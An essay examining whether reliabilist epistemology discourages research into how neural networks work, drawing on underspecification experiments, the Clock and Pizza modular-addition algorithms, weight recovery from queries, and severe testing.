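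Räz and Beisbart are replying to Sullivan, who holds that scientists can use networks to understand phenomena without understanding the networks better than they do now. She compared not knowing how a model works to not knowing how a program computes factorials. Räz and Beisbart think the comparison fails because people know what the factorial function is, since a short rule gives its value for every input.

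Their example is a network that recognises handwritten digits. Let f be the function that assigns the right digit to every possible image, and let f̂ be the function that the trained network computes. The images have 28 × 28 pixels. Even if every pixel were black or white, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10²³⁶. The standard collection has labels for 70,000 images, so nobody knows f the way people know the factorial function. Anyone who runs the network can compute f̂, but it is so complicated that researchers sometimes cannot predict how its value will change when the image changes slightly.

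There is also a more general gap in what people know about networks. Räz and Beisbart describe an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels in several standard image collections and trained networks on the result. The networks did badly on test images, as any classifier would, but did well on the training images, so they must have memorised the shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training set, yet when the labels are genuine it learns patterns that carry over to new images. Zhang and colleagues argued that the usual mathematical measures of a model's tendency to overfit could not explain the difference. By 2022 theorists had made progress, but mostly on simplified models.

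Räz and Beisbart infer that some networks probably succeed for the wrong reasons. They cite the pneumonia study, whose model rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Such a model predicts well for most patients without explaining what makes pneumonia dangerous. Until researchers know why a network succeeds, they cannot conclude that it provides a how-actually explanation of its subject.

This conclusion is limited to explanatory understanding. Räz and Beisbart accept that networks can suggest where to look for explanations and can add to objectual understanding, a grasp of how the items in a domain are connected, though the connections may be mere correlations. So Sullivan could be right about this weaker kind of understanding. The disagreement has continued, and Beisbart returns to the question of when networks provide explanatory understanding of the world in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*.

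Räz and Beisbart's remedy would suit a reliabilist. They hope for theorems that put an upper bound on a network's worst-case error, given assumptions about the data and the training algorithm. They think a network with such a guarantee is unlikely to depend on spurious correlations. However, the guarantee would extend only to data that satisfied the assumptions. If hospitals go on sending every patient with asthma to intensive care, the rule that these patients are low-risk will keep predicting correctly, and a theorem about patients treated in this way would not expose it. Theorems of this kind would still establish reliability by proof instead of by testing, so reliabilists have good reason to want them. Reliabilism therefore encourages at least one line of research into how networks work, which counts against step 5.

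### Scorzato on complexity

Scorzato focuses on the number and length of the assumptions behind a model. He defines a model's epistemic complexity as the minimal total length of the assumptions needed to derive its available results, across all possible formulations in any language. The assumptions must also connect the model to quantities that people can measure. The definition adapts Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. For example, a short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones, but a random string of the same length usually requires a program about as long as the string itself.

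Without the requirement about measurement, every network would count as trivially simple. Take a network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs. Its last layer in effect places each photograph on a scale from 0 (cat) to 1 (dog). Someone could invent a language with a word for positions on this scale and then describe the whole model in one line, saying that it answers "cat" below ½ and "dog" otherwise.

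Scorzato replies that the scale is not measurable, citing adversarial examples. These are images with changes too small for a person to see, but which a network classifies differently and with great confidence. An observer with ordinary eyesight could not tell whether such a photograph belonged near 0 or near 1, so she cannot measure positions on the scale. This reply depends on taking human vision as the standard of measurement, since a computer can read the pixels of a digital photograph exactly. Scorzato also admits that he has ruled out only the easy short formulation. A network might have a different one that is both short and measurable, though nobody has found it.

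In the meantime, he estimates complexity from the standard formulation. He thinks a typical established scientific model takes between about 100 and 10,000 characters to state, including the background science it depends on. Modern networks often have billions of weights. Scorzato thinks it would be legitimate to leave most of these out, and state just the architecture and the training procedure, only if the results did not depend on further details, and researchers have not found simple rules that guarantee this. So a full statement must include either the final weights or the starting weights and training data. A short program can often regenerate random starting weights, but it cannot regenerate a million photographs of moles, so the statement remains very long.

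Scorzato does not conclude that complex models are unreliable. Often no simpler model covers the same subject, and he would use simplicity only to choose between models that fit the data equally well. He thinks complexity does harm indirectly, in three ways.

The most basic problem is that nobody can list the assumptions of a very complex model, let alone review them, so it is hard to say exactly what we are testing when we test its reliability. Scorzato equates interpretability with simplicity, as he defines it, and regards it as a precondition for a plausible estimate of reliability.

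A second difficulty is estimating how likely a prediction is to be wrong. A statistician can start with a set of candidate models, assign each a prior probability and update on the data, but the result depends on which candidates she includes. In established sciences, researchers mostly agree on the serious alternatives. Scorzato calls these the state of the art, meaning the models that no other model beats on a given topic. One model beats another if it is simpler without being less accurate, or more accurate without being more complex. A network has so many variants of similar complexity that nobody can check which of them belong in this set.

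More data may not solve the problem. Statisticians have proved that, under certain conditions, the choice of prior probabilities stops mattering as data accumulate. But Scorzato points out that the basic theorems assume a fixed model, while in machine learning new models are far easier to produce than labelled data. The theorems also fail when a model has at least as many parameters as data points. Extended versions cover such models, but only by assuming that most parameters are close to zero.

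His third point is about long-term progress, which by his definition occurs when a state-of-the-art model becomes obsolete and stays obsolete. He argues, following Popper, that simple models make this easier. A theory with few assumptions leaves little room for small adjustments, so when it fails, the failure shows which assumption to replace. A developer can always adjust a network a little further, and each adjustment may improve one result and worsen another without anyone noticing.

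Suppose a new version of the melanoma classifier catches 93% of melanomas instead of 90%, but does worse than the old version on patients over eighty. By Scorzato's definition, the old version is not obsolete. He is right that developers could easily miss such a loss, but a separate test on patients over eighty would reveal it, and that test is black-box validation. A simpler model might have helped developers guess where to look, but they could not have learned from its simplicity how well it did on these patients.

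### How far Scorzato supports the argument

If Scorzato is right about the first two difficulties he raises, reliabilists may be unable to establish how reliable a network is without knowing more about it, which would be a problem for step 1. Only his point about progress supports step 6.

Scorzato also doesn't endorse step 3 as a general demand on science. He thinks people need to understand a model's assumptions, not every operation that leads from an input to an output. A physicist's simulation may perform millions of operations that nobody follows, but a few equations determine all of them. Scorzato calls the demand for a full understanding of the detailed mechanism "an act of desperation", appropriate only when no one knows which details matter. He thinks networks are in that situation, but a short list of rules that determined their behaviour would satisfy him even if no one could trace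 the computation.

He accordingly proposes several kinds of future research. Scientists could use networks to suggest measurable features, then build simpler models from those features. They could study tasks with a limited range of inputs, such as reading printed characters in a few fonts, where training might cover every case. Or they could analyse idealised networks, such as infinitely wide ones, whose behaviour mathematicians can calculate exactly. Someone who believes a classifier's outputs because of its record could take up any of these projects without rejecting reliabilism.

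### From belief to research

The main weakness of step 5 is that a theory of justification sets conditions for believing something, and people who meet those conditions may still have reason to investigate further. A cook can be justified in trusting her thermometer without knowing about thermal expansion, but physicists studied thermal expansion anyway, some because they wanted better thermometers and others out of curiosity.

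Durán could add that his question is when researchers are "justified in believing algorithms' outputs", and that he never offered his theory as a science of models. His contrast between reliabilism and transparency in the case of the face classifier was not meant to settle which is the better epistemology overall. On this reply, objecting that reliabilism does not explain networks is like objecting that the rules of evidence do not explain crime.

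Reliabilists may have their own reasons to study models. Durán mentions an experiment by van Rijn and Hutter in which the final performance of deep-learning models varied with how researchers chose the settings. Anyone who wants a reliable classifier therefore has reason to find out which settings matter. If the classifier fails on a new camera, knowing what it responds to could help the developers repair it. But they might also repair it by retraining it with added photographs from that camera, without learning anything about the mechanism. Reliability therefore gives a reason to study mechanisms in some circumstances, but trial and error will sometimes take less work.

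A separate and more ambitious reply to step 5 is that a reliability claim might itself require knowledge of a model's internals. The replies above rely only on the weaker point that someone can be justified in a belief and still want to know more.

### Discovery with opaque models

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) argues that opaque models can contribute to knowledge without being explained. He distinguishes the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with ideas, from the context of justification, in which they evaluate them. Scientists usually need access to a network's logic to validate its output as a finding in its own right, but if the output only suggests a hypothesis, they can test the hypothesis by other means.

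One of his examples comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometric properties were connected to its algebraic ones. They trained a network to predict an algebraic property called the signature from the geometric properties. Its predictions were correct about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, which suggested that the connection existed. The mathematicians then measured how sensitive the network's error was to each geometric property, and three stood out. They used these three to define a new quantity, the natural slope, and conjectured a formula relating it to the signature. After finding counterexamples to the first version, they revised the conjecture and proved it.

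The proof does not mention the network, so the theorem would be just as secure if the network had been wrong about every knot. Duede argues that the mathematicians' measurement of sensitivity concerned only the inputs, which were never opaque, though it may look like interpretation of the network. Duede adds that a slower search through combinations of inputs would have achieved the same result.

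His other example is predicting where earthquake aftershocks will occur. Existing theory did this with an AUC of 0.583, only a little better than chance, while a network reached 0.85. Seismologists compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found that three they had not thought relevant accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. They could use these quantities to improve the theory without knowing whether the network represented any of them internally.

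These cases show that science can progress with the help of models that nobody understands. They do not quite refute step 6, which is about progress in understanding the models themselves, because the mathematicians learned about knots and the seismologists about aftershocks. But the same strategy could work for understanding networks. A researcher might use one opaque model to generate a hypothesis about what certain neurons in another model do, and then test it by intervening on those neurons. The researcher would not need to justify the hypothesis beforehand, because the intervention would provide the justification.

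### Which hypotheses are worth pursuing

Between having an idea and accepting it, scientists have to decide whether it is worth the trouble of investigating. Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025), in *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, treat this decision as a matter of costs and benefits. Investigating a hypothesis H can end with scientists accepting it, rejecting it or remaining undecided. Each outcome has some epistemic value V, some cost C and some probability Pr, given that they pursue H. How worthwhile it is to pursue H is the expected value minus the expected cost:

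W(H) = [V(accept)Pr(accept) + V(reject)Pr(reject) + V(undecided)Pr(undecided)] − [C(accept)Pr(accept) + C(reject)Pr(reject) + C(undecided)Pr(undecided)].

Let H be the mechanism claim that certain neurons in the melanoma classifier respond to ragged borders. In an invented example, investigating H has a 0.3 probability of leading us to accept it, which would be worth 10 units, a 0.5 probability of leading us to reject it, worth 4, and a 0.2 probability of leaving us undecided, worth 0. The expected value is 3 + 2 + 0 = 5, so the investigation is not worth doing if it takes resources worth 6 units whatever the outcome, but it becomes worth doing if a new method for examining neurons reduces that to 2. The calculation doesn't depend on whether doctors are already justified in believing the classifier's labels, so H may be well worth investigating even if they are entirely justified.

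Curtis-Trudel and colleagues write that a network can make hypotheses more worthwhile by making them more plausible, suggesting ones that would be fruitful if true, or reducing the resources needed to investigate them. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, does all three. Determining a protein's shape by experiment can take weeks or months, while a prediction takes seconds, and a public database now holds more than 214 million predictions. Biologists mostly treat them as hypotheses for further work. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues acknowledge, citing Durán, that a network's reliability is one reason to find its suggestions plausible. But good results on held-out data do not guarantee good results elsewhere, so biologists also consider whether a predicted shape fits what they know about similar proteins.

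Under the same framework, reliance on opaque models could slow research into mechanisms after all. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues imagine a hundred ideas that cost the same to pursue, one of which is the most valuable. If a new method makes the other ninety-nine much cheaper, it may become reasonable to pursue those instead. A laboratory with a limited budget might therefore reasonably drop research on mechanism if the most valuable idea is a hypothesis about how a network works and the others are predictions that the network makes cheaper. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues also warn that the ease of using deep learning can make ideas seem more worth pursuing than they are, which would increase the effect.

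This would support step 6 better than step 5 does, but it is an argument about relative costs. It would apply equally to a laboratory whose members had never heard of reliabilism or rejected it, and cheaper methods of studying networks would weaken it.

### The value of understanding

Another version of the objection is about value. If only true outputs matter, then understanding a model seems to add nothing once its outputs are true. Reliabilism as a theory of knowledge faces a similar, well-known problem, which Linda Zagzebski illustrates with espresso. A reliable espresso machine is valuable because it makes good espresso, but if two cups taste equally good, the one from the reliable machine is no better for having come from it. Likewise, if a reliable process is valuable only because it leads to true beliefs, a true belief is no better for having come from one. Jonathan Kvanvig calls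 this the swamping problem, because the value of truth swamps the value of reliability.

Zagzebski and Kvanvig asked why knowledge is better than merely true belief. Their problem can be extended naturally to the understanding of models. If coming from a reliable classifier does not make a correct diagnosis better, it is hard to see how someone's knowing which neurons were active could.

Alvin Goldman and Erik Olsson answer the original problem by pointing out that someone who has reached a true belief by a reliable process is more likely to have true beliefs in future than someone who was lucky, because she will probably use the same process again on similar questions. Durán and Formanek used a similar inequality to compare reliable and lucky systems. The answer works for a doctor who will use the classifier again tomorrow, but not for the last patient before the hospital withdraws it. Reliability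 therefore usually adds value to a true belief, but not in every case.

Knowing a mechanism can be valuable for the same reason. A doctor who learns that the classifier depends partly on the colour balance of the clinic's camera knows to be careful when the clinic replaces the camera. Her knowledge helps her avoid later errors, though it doesn't improve any diagnosis that was already correct.

Goldman and Olsson also suggest that people can come to value something for its own sake after first valuing it as a means. People may have come to value reliable processes this way, and perhaps understanding too. This is a weaker defence, because it explains why people value these things without showing that they are right to.

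A more direct reply is to reject the assumption that only true outputs matter. Many reliabilists think that true belief is the fundamental epistemic good, but a belief about what a neuron does can be as true as a belief about a mole, and nothing in reliabilism favours the belief about the mole. The value version of the objection therefore applies only to someone who cares about nothing but a model's outputs. It doesn't apply to Durán, who denies that accuracy alone gives a classifier scientific merit.

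Reliabilists still have to account for Kvanvig's own view that understanding has a distinctive value, which lies in grasping how pieces of information fit together. A researcher might have a thousand true and reliably formed beliefs about individual neurons without seeing how the neurons jointly produce a label. A colleague who does see this seems to have something valuable that she lacks. A reliabilist could reply that he simply has more true beliefs, namely beliefs about how the neurons are connected. Philosophers disagree about whether having such beliefs is all there is to understanding.

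### The premises still in dispute

Step 1 is disputed as a theory of justification, though nobody doubts that it describes what reliabilists believe. Duede wrote in 2022 that no one had yet established an epistemology that counts network outputs as reliable without appealing to either the network's logic or "mere inductive grounds" such as test accuracy. Durán offers his scientific and social indicators to fill this gap.

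Everyone can accept that step 2 is possible, but it remains open how far networks with the same performance differ in practice, and whether the differences matter for anything people want to know. Step 3 is plausible for how-actually explanations, but Scorzato would accept less than a full mechanism, and objectual understanding requires less than an explanation. Step 4 then follows only in its weaker form, for mechanisms that would produce the same performance. Step 5 has the least support, and without it the limits of performance evidence do not show that reliabilists cannot contribute to the study of how models work.

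## Equal performance and different mechanisms

According to step 2 of the argument, two models can perform equally well but work differently. Whether this is true depends on what counts as performing equally well, since fewer mechanisms can meet a stricter standard. By a loose standard, two versions of the melanoma classifier perform equally well if each labels 90% of the same set of test photographs correctly, even if they make their mistakes on different moles. A stricter standard requires them to agree on the label of every possible photograph, but lets their confidence differ, so one version might give a mole a score of 0.99 and the other 0.6. A still stricter standard requires them to give every possible photograph exactly the same score.

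### Networks with the same test score

An accuracy figure does not show which examples a model got right. Two classifiers that each classify 90% of the photographs correctly will disagree on 20% of them if they never misclassify the same photograph. In 2019 and 2020, two groups of researchers measured how much networks differ when they have the same design and training data and almost the same score.

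McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, made 100 copies of Google's pretrained language model BERT. They fine-tuned each copy separately, training it further to decide whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of an added final layer. On new sentence pairs of the same kind as the training pairs, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

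McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to detect reliance on shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "implied" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. This gives the wrong answer for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, while guessing would have given 50%. On pairs such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager", it ranged from 4% to 76%.

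A copy that scores 0% on the swapped sentences behaves exactly as if it followed the shortcut, but one that scores 66% cannot be following it consistently. The ordinary test gave slight evidence of these differences. All the scores were within 1.2 points of each other, yet two copies disagreed on 6.9% of the examples on average.

Different behaviour on HANS is evidence of some internal difference, but not of what it is. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up in which Juneja and colleagues compared the weights of the 100 copies. Two networks are mode-connected if there is a path between their weights along which the error stays low. Sorting the copies by mode connectivity gave essentially the same two groups as sorting them by their success on this part of HANS. The difference in behaviour therefore corresponds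 to a difference in the weights, but this grouping does not show what either group computes.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, investigated the same problem in several fields. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. They illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic, in which β is the rate of transmission and D is the average number of days a person is infectious. At the start of an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so one can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not β or D separately. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2. Both settings fit the early data, but by the model's equations about 30% of the population will be infected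 at the peak under the first setting and less than 5% under the second.

D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with a more familiar kind of failure. For example, one network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink predicted the diagnosis in the training images, so any network that did as well as possible on those images would have used it, and retraining would not have helped. When the training procedure is underspecified, however, the networks it produces can have different faults, depending on the random numbers used in training.

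Their main image experiment used 50 networks of a standard design, ResNet-50, that differed only in these random numbers. The networks correctly labeled 75.9% of ordinary test images on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A network's score on ordinary images gave little indication of its score on corrupted ones. On average, any two of the networks gave different labels to 16% of the ordinary images and to 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

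Two medical experiments by D'Amour and colleagues resemble the melanoma example. They trained ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in diabetics, and the copies' results varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. They also trained ten copies of a classifier of skin conditions and compared the copies' accuracy on different skin types. Accuracy varied more between copies for type IV, on a standard scale from light to dark skin, than it did overall. When they shuffled the skin types among the images at random, they found as much variation only 3% of the time. For type II the figure was 29%, so chance could easily explain the variation there. They describe the skin results as exploratory, but a hospital choosing between two copies of such a classifier could not safely assume that equal test scores meant equal accuracy for all its patients.

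Chance also affects the ordinary scores, because a finite test set favours some copies over others by luck. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. Among copies of the smaller model, the error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the paper estimates that this would have been only 0.21 points on an unlimited supply of similar examples. Most of the apparent differences between those copies therefore came from the particular examples in the test set. For the larger model the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the differences were real. The range from 0% to 66% on HANS is far too wide to be explained by the choice of test examples.

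The models in these experiments are now old and small, and it is not obvious how the results apply to current ones. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their image experiment with 30 copies of a bigger network that had much more training. These copies disagreed less often, on 6% of ordinary images and 25% of those in ObjectNet. But the larger BERT was less stable than the smaller one, so size alone does not seem to determine stability. Developers also test current language models on many benchmarks instead of one held-out set, and each additional test can rule out some mechanisms that would have passed the others.

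### Machines that no test can tell apart

In 1956 Edward F. Moore proved that no finite series of inputs and outputs is enough to identify a completely unknown finite-state machine among all the possible ones. A finite-state machine is a simple type of machine with a limited number of internal states. Each input moves it from one state to another, and it produces outputs along the way. Even a very long test of such a machine therefore cannot eliminate every mechanism but the right one.

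For example, suppose a box has a button and a lamp, and the lamp stays dark while someone presses the button 1,000 times. The lamp may not be connected to the button, or the box may contain a counter that lights the lamp on the 1,001st press. One more press would distinguish these two possibilities, but it would not rule out a counter that lights the lamp on the 2,000th press. However many times someone presses the button, the counter could be set to a higher number.

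The proof assumes that the experimenter has no idea how many states the machine has. If she knows that neither of two candidate machines has more than n states, and knows which state each one starts in, then some sequence of at most 2n − 1 inputs will reveal any difference in their behaviour. People usually know the size and design of a neural network, so Moore's result doesn't apply to networks directly. But a practical version of the problem remains, because nobody can test a network on every possible image.

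Other pairs of machines would behave identically even in an infinite test. A lamp that switches between on and off at each press of a button could be controlled by a machine with two states, or by one with four states that cycles through on, off, on, off. The lamps would match after every press, but an engineer who opened the machines would find different mechanisms, just as a programmer who read the two factorial programs would find different procedures.

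### Two ways of adding on a clock face

These examples are artificial, and the four-state lamp has two states it doesn't need. But training can also produce networks whose labels match on every input even though they work in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to do modular addition, in which numbers start again from 0 after reaching a limit, as hours do on a clock. The limit was 59, so a tester could check all 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs of numbers.

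Nanda and colleagues found a network that did modular addition by what Zhong and colleagues later called the Clock algorithm. Zhong and colleagues discovered a second algorithm, Pizza, in networks with a slightly different design. Both are easier to follow on an ordinary clock face, where sums wrap around at 12, the 12 at the top stands for 0, and each hour is 30°.

Take the sum 5 + 9, which is 14, or 2 on the clock. In both algorithms the network represents 5 as an arrow of length 1 pointing at 150° and 9 as an arrow pointing at 270°. The Clock algorithm adds the angles. The total is 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is 2 o'clock. Since the network has the cosines and sines of the angles rather than the angles themselves, it has to use the identities

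cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,
sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

This involves multiplying components of one arrow by components of the other.

The Pizza algorithm averages the arrows. For 5 and 9, the average points halfway between them, at 210°, and has length 0.5. Doubling 210° gives 420°, which is 60° again, so the answer is still 2. For some pairs, such as 1 and 11, the average points in the direction opposite to half the sum of their angles, at 0° instead of 180°. Doubling still works because it turns the 180° difference into a full turn. The averages that lead to a given answer therefore lie in two opposite slices of the circle.

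A network can approximately double an angle without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every angle t. The average of the arrows for 5 and 9 has the components 0.5 cos 210° ≈ −0.433 and 0.5 sin 210° = −0.25. Subtracting the absolute value of the second from that of the first gives 0.183. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives 0.354, which approximates the sine component. An arrow with these two results as its components points at about 63°, and the nearest hour is 2.

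The algorithms differ in the scores they assign. For inputs a and b, the score of a candidate answer c on the 12-hour face is

Clock: cos(30°(a + b − c)),
Pizza: |cos(15°(a − b))| × cos(30°(a + b − c)).

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the length of the average arrow, which depends on how far apart the inputs are. Here are the scores of the correct answer for four sums that all equal 2:

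| Sum | Difference between inputs | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 + 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 5 + 9 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 + 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

In the first three rows, both algorithms give the answer 2 a higher score than any other answer, so someone who saw only the labels could not tell the algorithms apart. The difference is visible in the scores, because the Pizza score falls as the distance between the inputs grows.

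The last row shows a real failure of the Pizza algorithm, which occurs whenever the two inputs are opposite each other on the clock, as in 0 + 6. Their arrows point at 0° and 180° and cancel out, so their average is at the centre of the circle and has no direction to double. The arrows for 1 and 7 also cancel out, so no further calculation on the average could distinguish 1 + 7 = 8 from 0 + 6 = 6.

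A network can repair the failure by adding a second circle with a different frequency, on which each hour is 60° instead of 30°. On this circle, 0 and 6 both lie at 0°, so their average has length 1, and reversing it gives 180°, the position of 6 on the original clock. Similarly, 1 and 7 both lie at 60°, and reversing their average gives 240°, the position of 8. The second circle gives wrong answers for inputs that are close together, such as 6 for 0 + 0. But the right answer will always have the highest total if the second circle's scores have a positive weight smaller than that of the first circle's scores.

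Zhong and colleagues found pairs of circles like these in one of their trained networks, which had six circles. The network got about 32.8% of the sums right with only one circle left, and about 100% with all six. The extra circles contributed little by the end of training, since the three main circles alone gave the right answer 99.7% of the time. No two numbers are exactly opposite when the limit is odd, but nearly opposite ones still produce short arrows and therefore unreliable answers.

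To find out which algorithm a network used, Zhong and colleagues measured how much the correct answer's score depended on the difference between the inputs, a − b. They divided the score's average spread among pairs with the same difference by its spread among all pairs. A low ratio means that the difference largely determines the score, as the Pizza formula predicts. The ratio was 0.17 for the network they suspected of using the Pizza algorithm and 0.85 for the suspected Clock network. They also isolated single circles in the suspected Pizza network and compared its scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation, and the Clock formula for about 75%.

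Both networks were transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Their attention mechanism combines information from different parts of the input and can be used to multiply. Zhong and colleagues had fixed the attention in the first network so that it could not multiply in this way. When they varied the strength of attention across many networks, those with weak attention tended to use the Pizza algorithm and those with strong attention the Clock algorithm, though some may have used a mixture. A reliabilist could therefore object that the two networks did not share all of Durán's indicators, which include the choice of architecture. The copies of BERT had the same architecture but did not agree on every input.

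Most of the networks used neither algorithm in a recognisable form. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The others arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future work. So even on a simple task, networks could perform perfectly using several different mechanisms, some of which nobody had yet described.

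The scores support the Pizza hypothesis over the Clock hypothesis, but they do not prove it. A network could compute a sum with the Clock algorithm and then shrink the scores according to the distance between the inputs, and its scores would match the Pizza formula exactly. Such a network seems unlikely to arise in training, but that judgement depends on knowing how networks learn. Isolating single circles provides stronger evidence because it changes the network itself.

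### Recovering the weights from the outputs

A tester who knows enough about a network's design can learn much more from its numerical outputs. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that a tester can often work out all of a network's weights just by choosing inputs and observing the outputs. The proof covers networks whose neurons use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with 0.

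A network with one input x and one hidden neuron shows the basic idea. Its output is

v × ReLU(wx + b),

where w and v are the weights into and out of the neuron and b is a constant. If w and v are positive, the graph of the output is flat until x = −b/w, where the neuron switches on, and then rises with slope vw. By trying different inputs, a tester can find the bend and measure the slope. If the bend is at 3 and the slope is 6, the weights might be w = 2 and v = 3, with b = −6. But w = 1 and v = 6, with b = −3, would give exactly the same graph. Doubling the weight into a neuron and halving the weight out of it never makes a difference, so no experiment on the outputs can distinguish these possibilities. The order of the neurons in a layer makes no difference either. Rolnick and Körding therefore aim to recover the weights only up to rescaling and reordering.

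When a network has many inputs, each neuron in the first layer switches on or off at a flat boundary in the space of inputs. The boundaries of later neurons bend where they cross those of earlier neurons and are flat elsewhere. Rolnick and Körding's algorithm queries the network along many lines to find points where the slope of the output changes. It works out the boundary near each point and checks whether the boundary stays flat far from that point. A boundary that stays flat belongs to a first-layer neuron, and its position gives that neuron's weights up to rescaling. The algorithm then follows the remaining boundaries and calculates the weights between layers from how sharply those boundaries bend.

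The theorem requires each layer to be fully connected to the next and the boundaries of connected neurons to cross. It also requires neighbouring regions of the input space, which differ in which neurons are on, to have different linear formulas for the output. According to *Universal Joint Approximation of Manifolds and Densities by Simple Injective Flows* (2021), there seems to be no simple way to check this last condition, even when the weights are available. Rolnick and Körding also describe networks in which one neuron is always off when another is on, and such networks are not vanishingly rare. The weight between two such neurons can change slightly without affecting any output, so it cannot be recovered.

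In experiments, Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and most of the second layer of two-layer networks, with very small errors. The networks were tiny by current standards, with ten neurons in most layers. The method needs precise numerical outputs, so a developer could defeat it by adding noise to those outputs. It also doesn't work for networks with pooling layers, which are common in image classifiers.

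Rolnick and Körding's theorem is consistent with Moore's because it assumes that the machine is a network of a certain kind, while Moore's experimenter assumes only that it has finitely many states. A sufficiently large table of stored answers could give the same outputs as the network on every digital image, so no one could tell them apart by querying them.

For the networks that the theorem covers, step 2 fails under the strictest standard. If two of these networks give the same numerical outputs for every input, they have the same weights, apart from trivial differences, so they work in the same way. However, the usual measures of performance capture only a small part of this behaviour. A test score summarises the labels for a few thousand inputs, whereas Rolnick and Körding use exact outputs for inputs they choose, without needing to know whether the outputs are correct. A critic can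 therefore still say that reliability leaves the mechanism open, but not that black-box access must always do so.

### From weights to an explanation

Recovering a network's weights only gives an outsider what its developers already have. Zhong and colleagues had the weights of every network they trained, but most of the algorithms remained unexplained.

A network's weights, together with its design and the input, determine every activation and output, so they also determine which claims about its mechanism are true. But a person who has the weights may be unable to work out which claims those are. In Creel's terms, knowing the weights is closer to having the code than to knowing the algorithm. A person with the weights can predict the output for any input by running the network and still not know what the parts of the calculation are for.

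Someone who knows that a network uses the Pizza algorithm can predict, without running it, that its scores will be low when the two inputs are nearly opposite on its circles, and that removing all but one circle will cause errors on those pairs. She can also explain why a second circle corrects those errors. Her explanation leaves out nearly all the individual weights and would apply equally to another network that used the same algorithm with different weights.

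Whether networks with different weights have different mechanisms depends on how finely we describe them. The Clock and Pizza algorithms both place numbers on circles and find the sum from an angle, but they combine the two arrows differently. A researcher who asks only whether a network uses circles will therefore put them in the same category. Reliabilists face a similar choice of description in the generality problem. A claim about mechanism is incomplete until it specifies the level of description, and even then researchers may find more than one circuit that fits the same weights.

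This affects how much the experiments on BERT and ResNet-50 support step 2. The experiments show that networks with nearly equal scores can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, so they must differ in ways that matter for those inputs, but they may still have something important in common. Two copies of the melanoma classifier might both respond to ragged borders and differ only in how much weight they give to colour. A doctor could then examine either copy to find out whether the classifier uses borders at all, but would need to know how the copies differ before changing cameras.

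## What experiments on inputs and outputs can show about a model

A doctor who cannot see the weights of the melanoma classifier can still choose which photographs to give it. Suppose she thinks it responds to ragged borders, while a colleague thinks it responds to uneven colour. The classifier's test score cannot show who is right, because the two features nearly always occur together in the test photographs. So she takes 100 photographs that the classifier labels "melanoma", smooths the border of each mole with an image editor and leaves the colour alone. Most of the melanoma scores should fall if she is right, and hardly change if her colleague is right.

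Unlike validation, this experiment doesn't require the ground truth, and an edited mole has no correct diagnosis anyway. The doctor needs inputs for which the rival hypotheses predict different outputs. Suppose the score for any one photograph has a 90% chance of falling if the classifier responds to borders, and a 10% chance if it responds to colour. By Bayes' theorem, a single fall multiplies the odds in favour of borders by 9.

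Much of what researchers believe about language models rests on behavioural evidence, which treats the model as a black box. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this from evidence about what information a model's activations encode and evidence about whether the model uses that information. It ranks the last kind as the strongest for claims about machine cognition, but finds that behavioural evidence dominates in every area it reviews.

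### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, proposes that data agreeing with a hypothesis support it only if the hypothesis would probably have failed the test had it been false. She calls a test that meets this standard severe, and she applies the standard to neural networks in *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a post on her blog Error Statistics. The standard should appeal to reliabilists, because it makes the strength of evidence depend on how likely the testing method is to pass a false hypothesis.

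A test can be severe against one alternative hypothesis and weak against another. When the doctor smooths a ragged border, she may also blur the edge between the mole and the surrounding skin. If the scores fall, that counts against her colleague's hypothesis about colour, but the classifier might be responding to sharp edges instead of ragged ones. She could check by blurring the edges of moles without changing their outlines.

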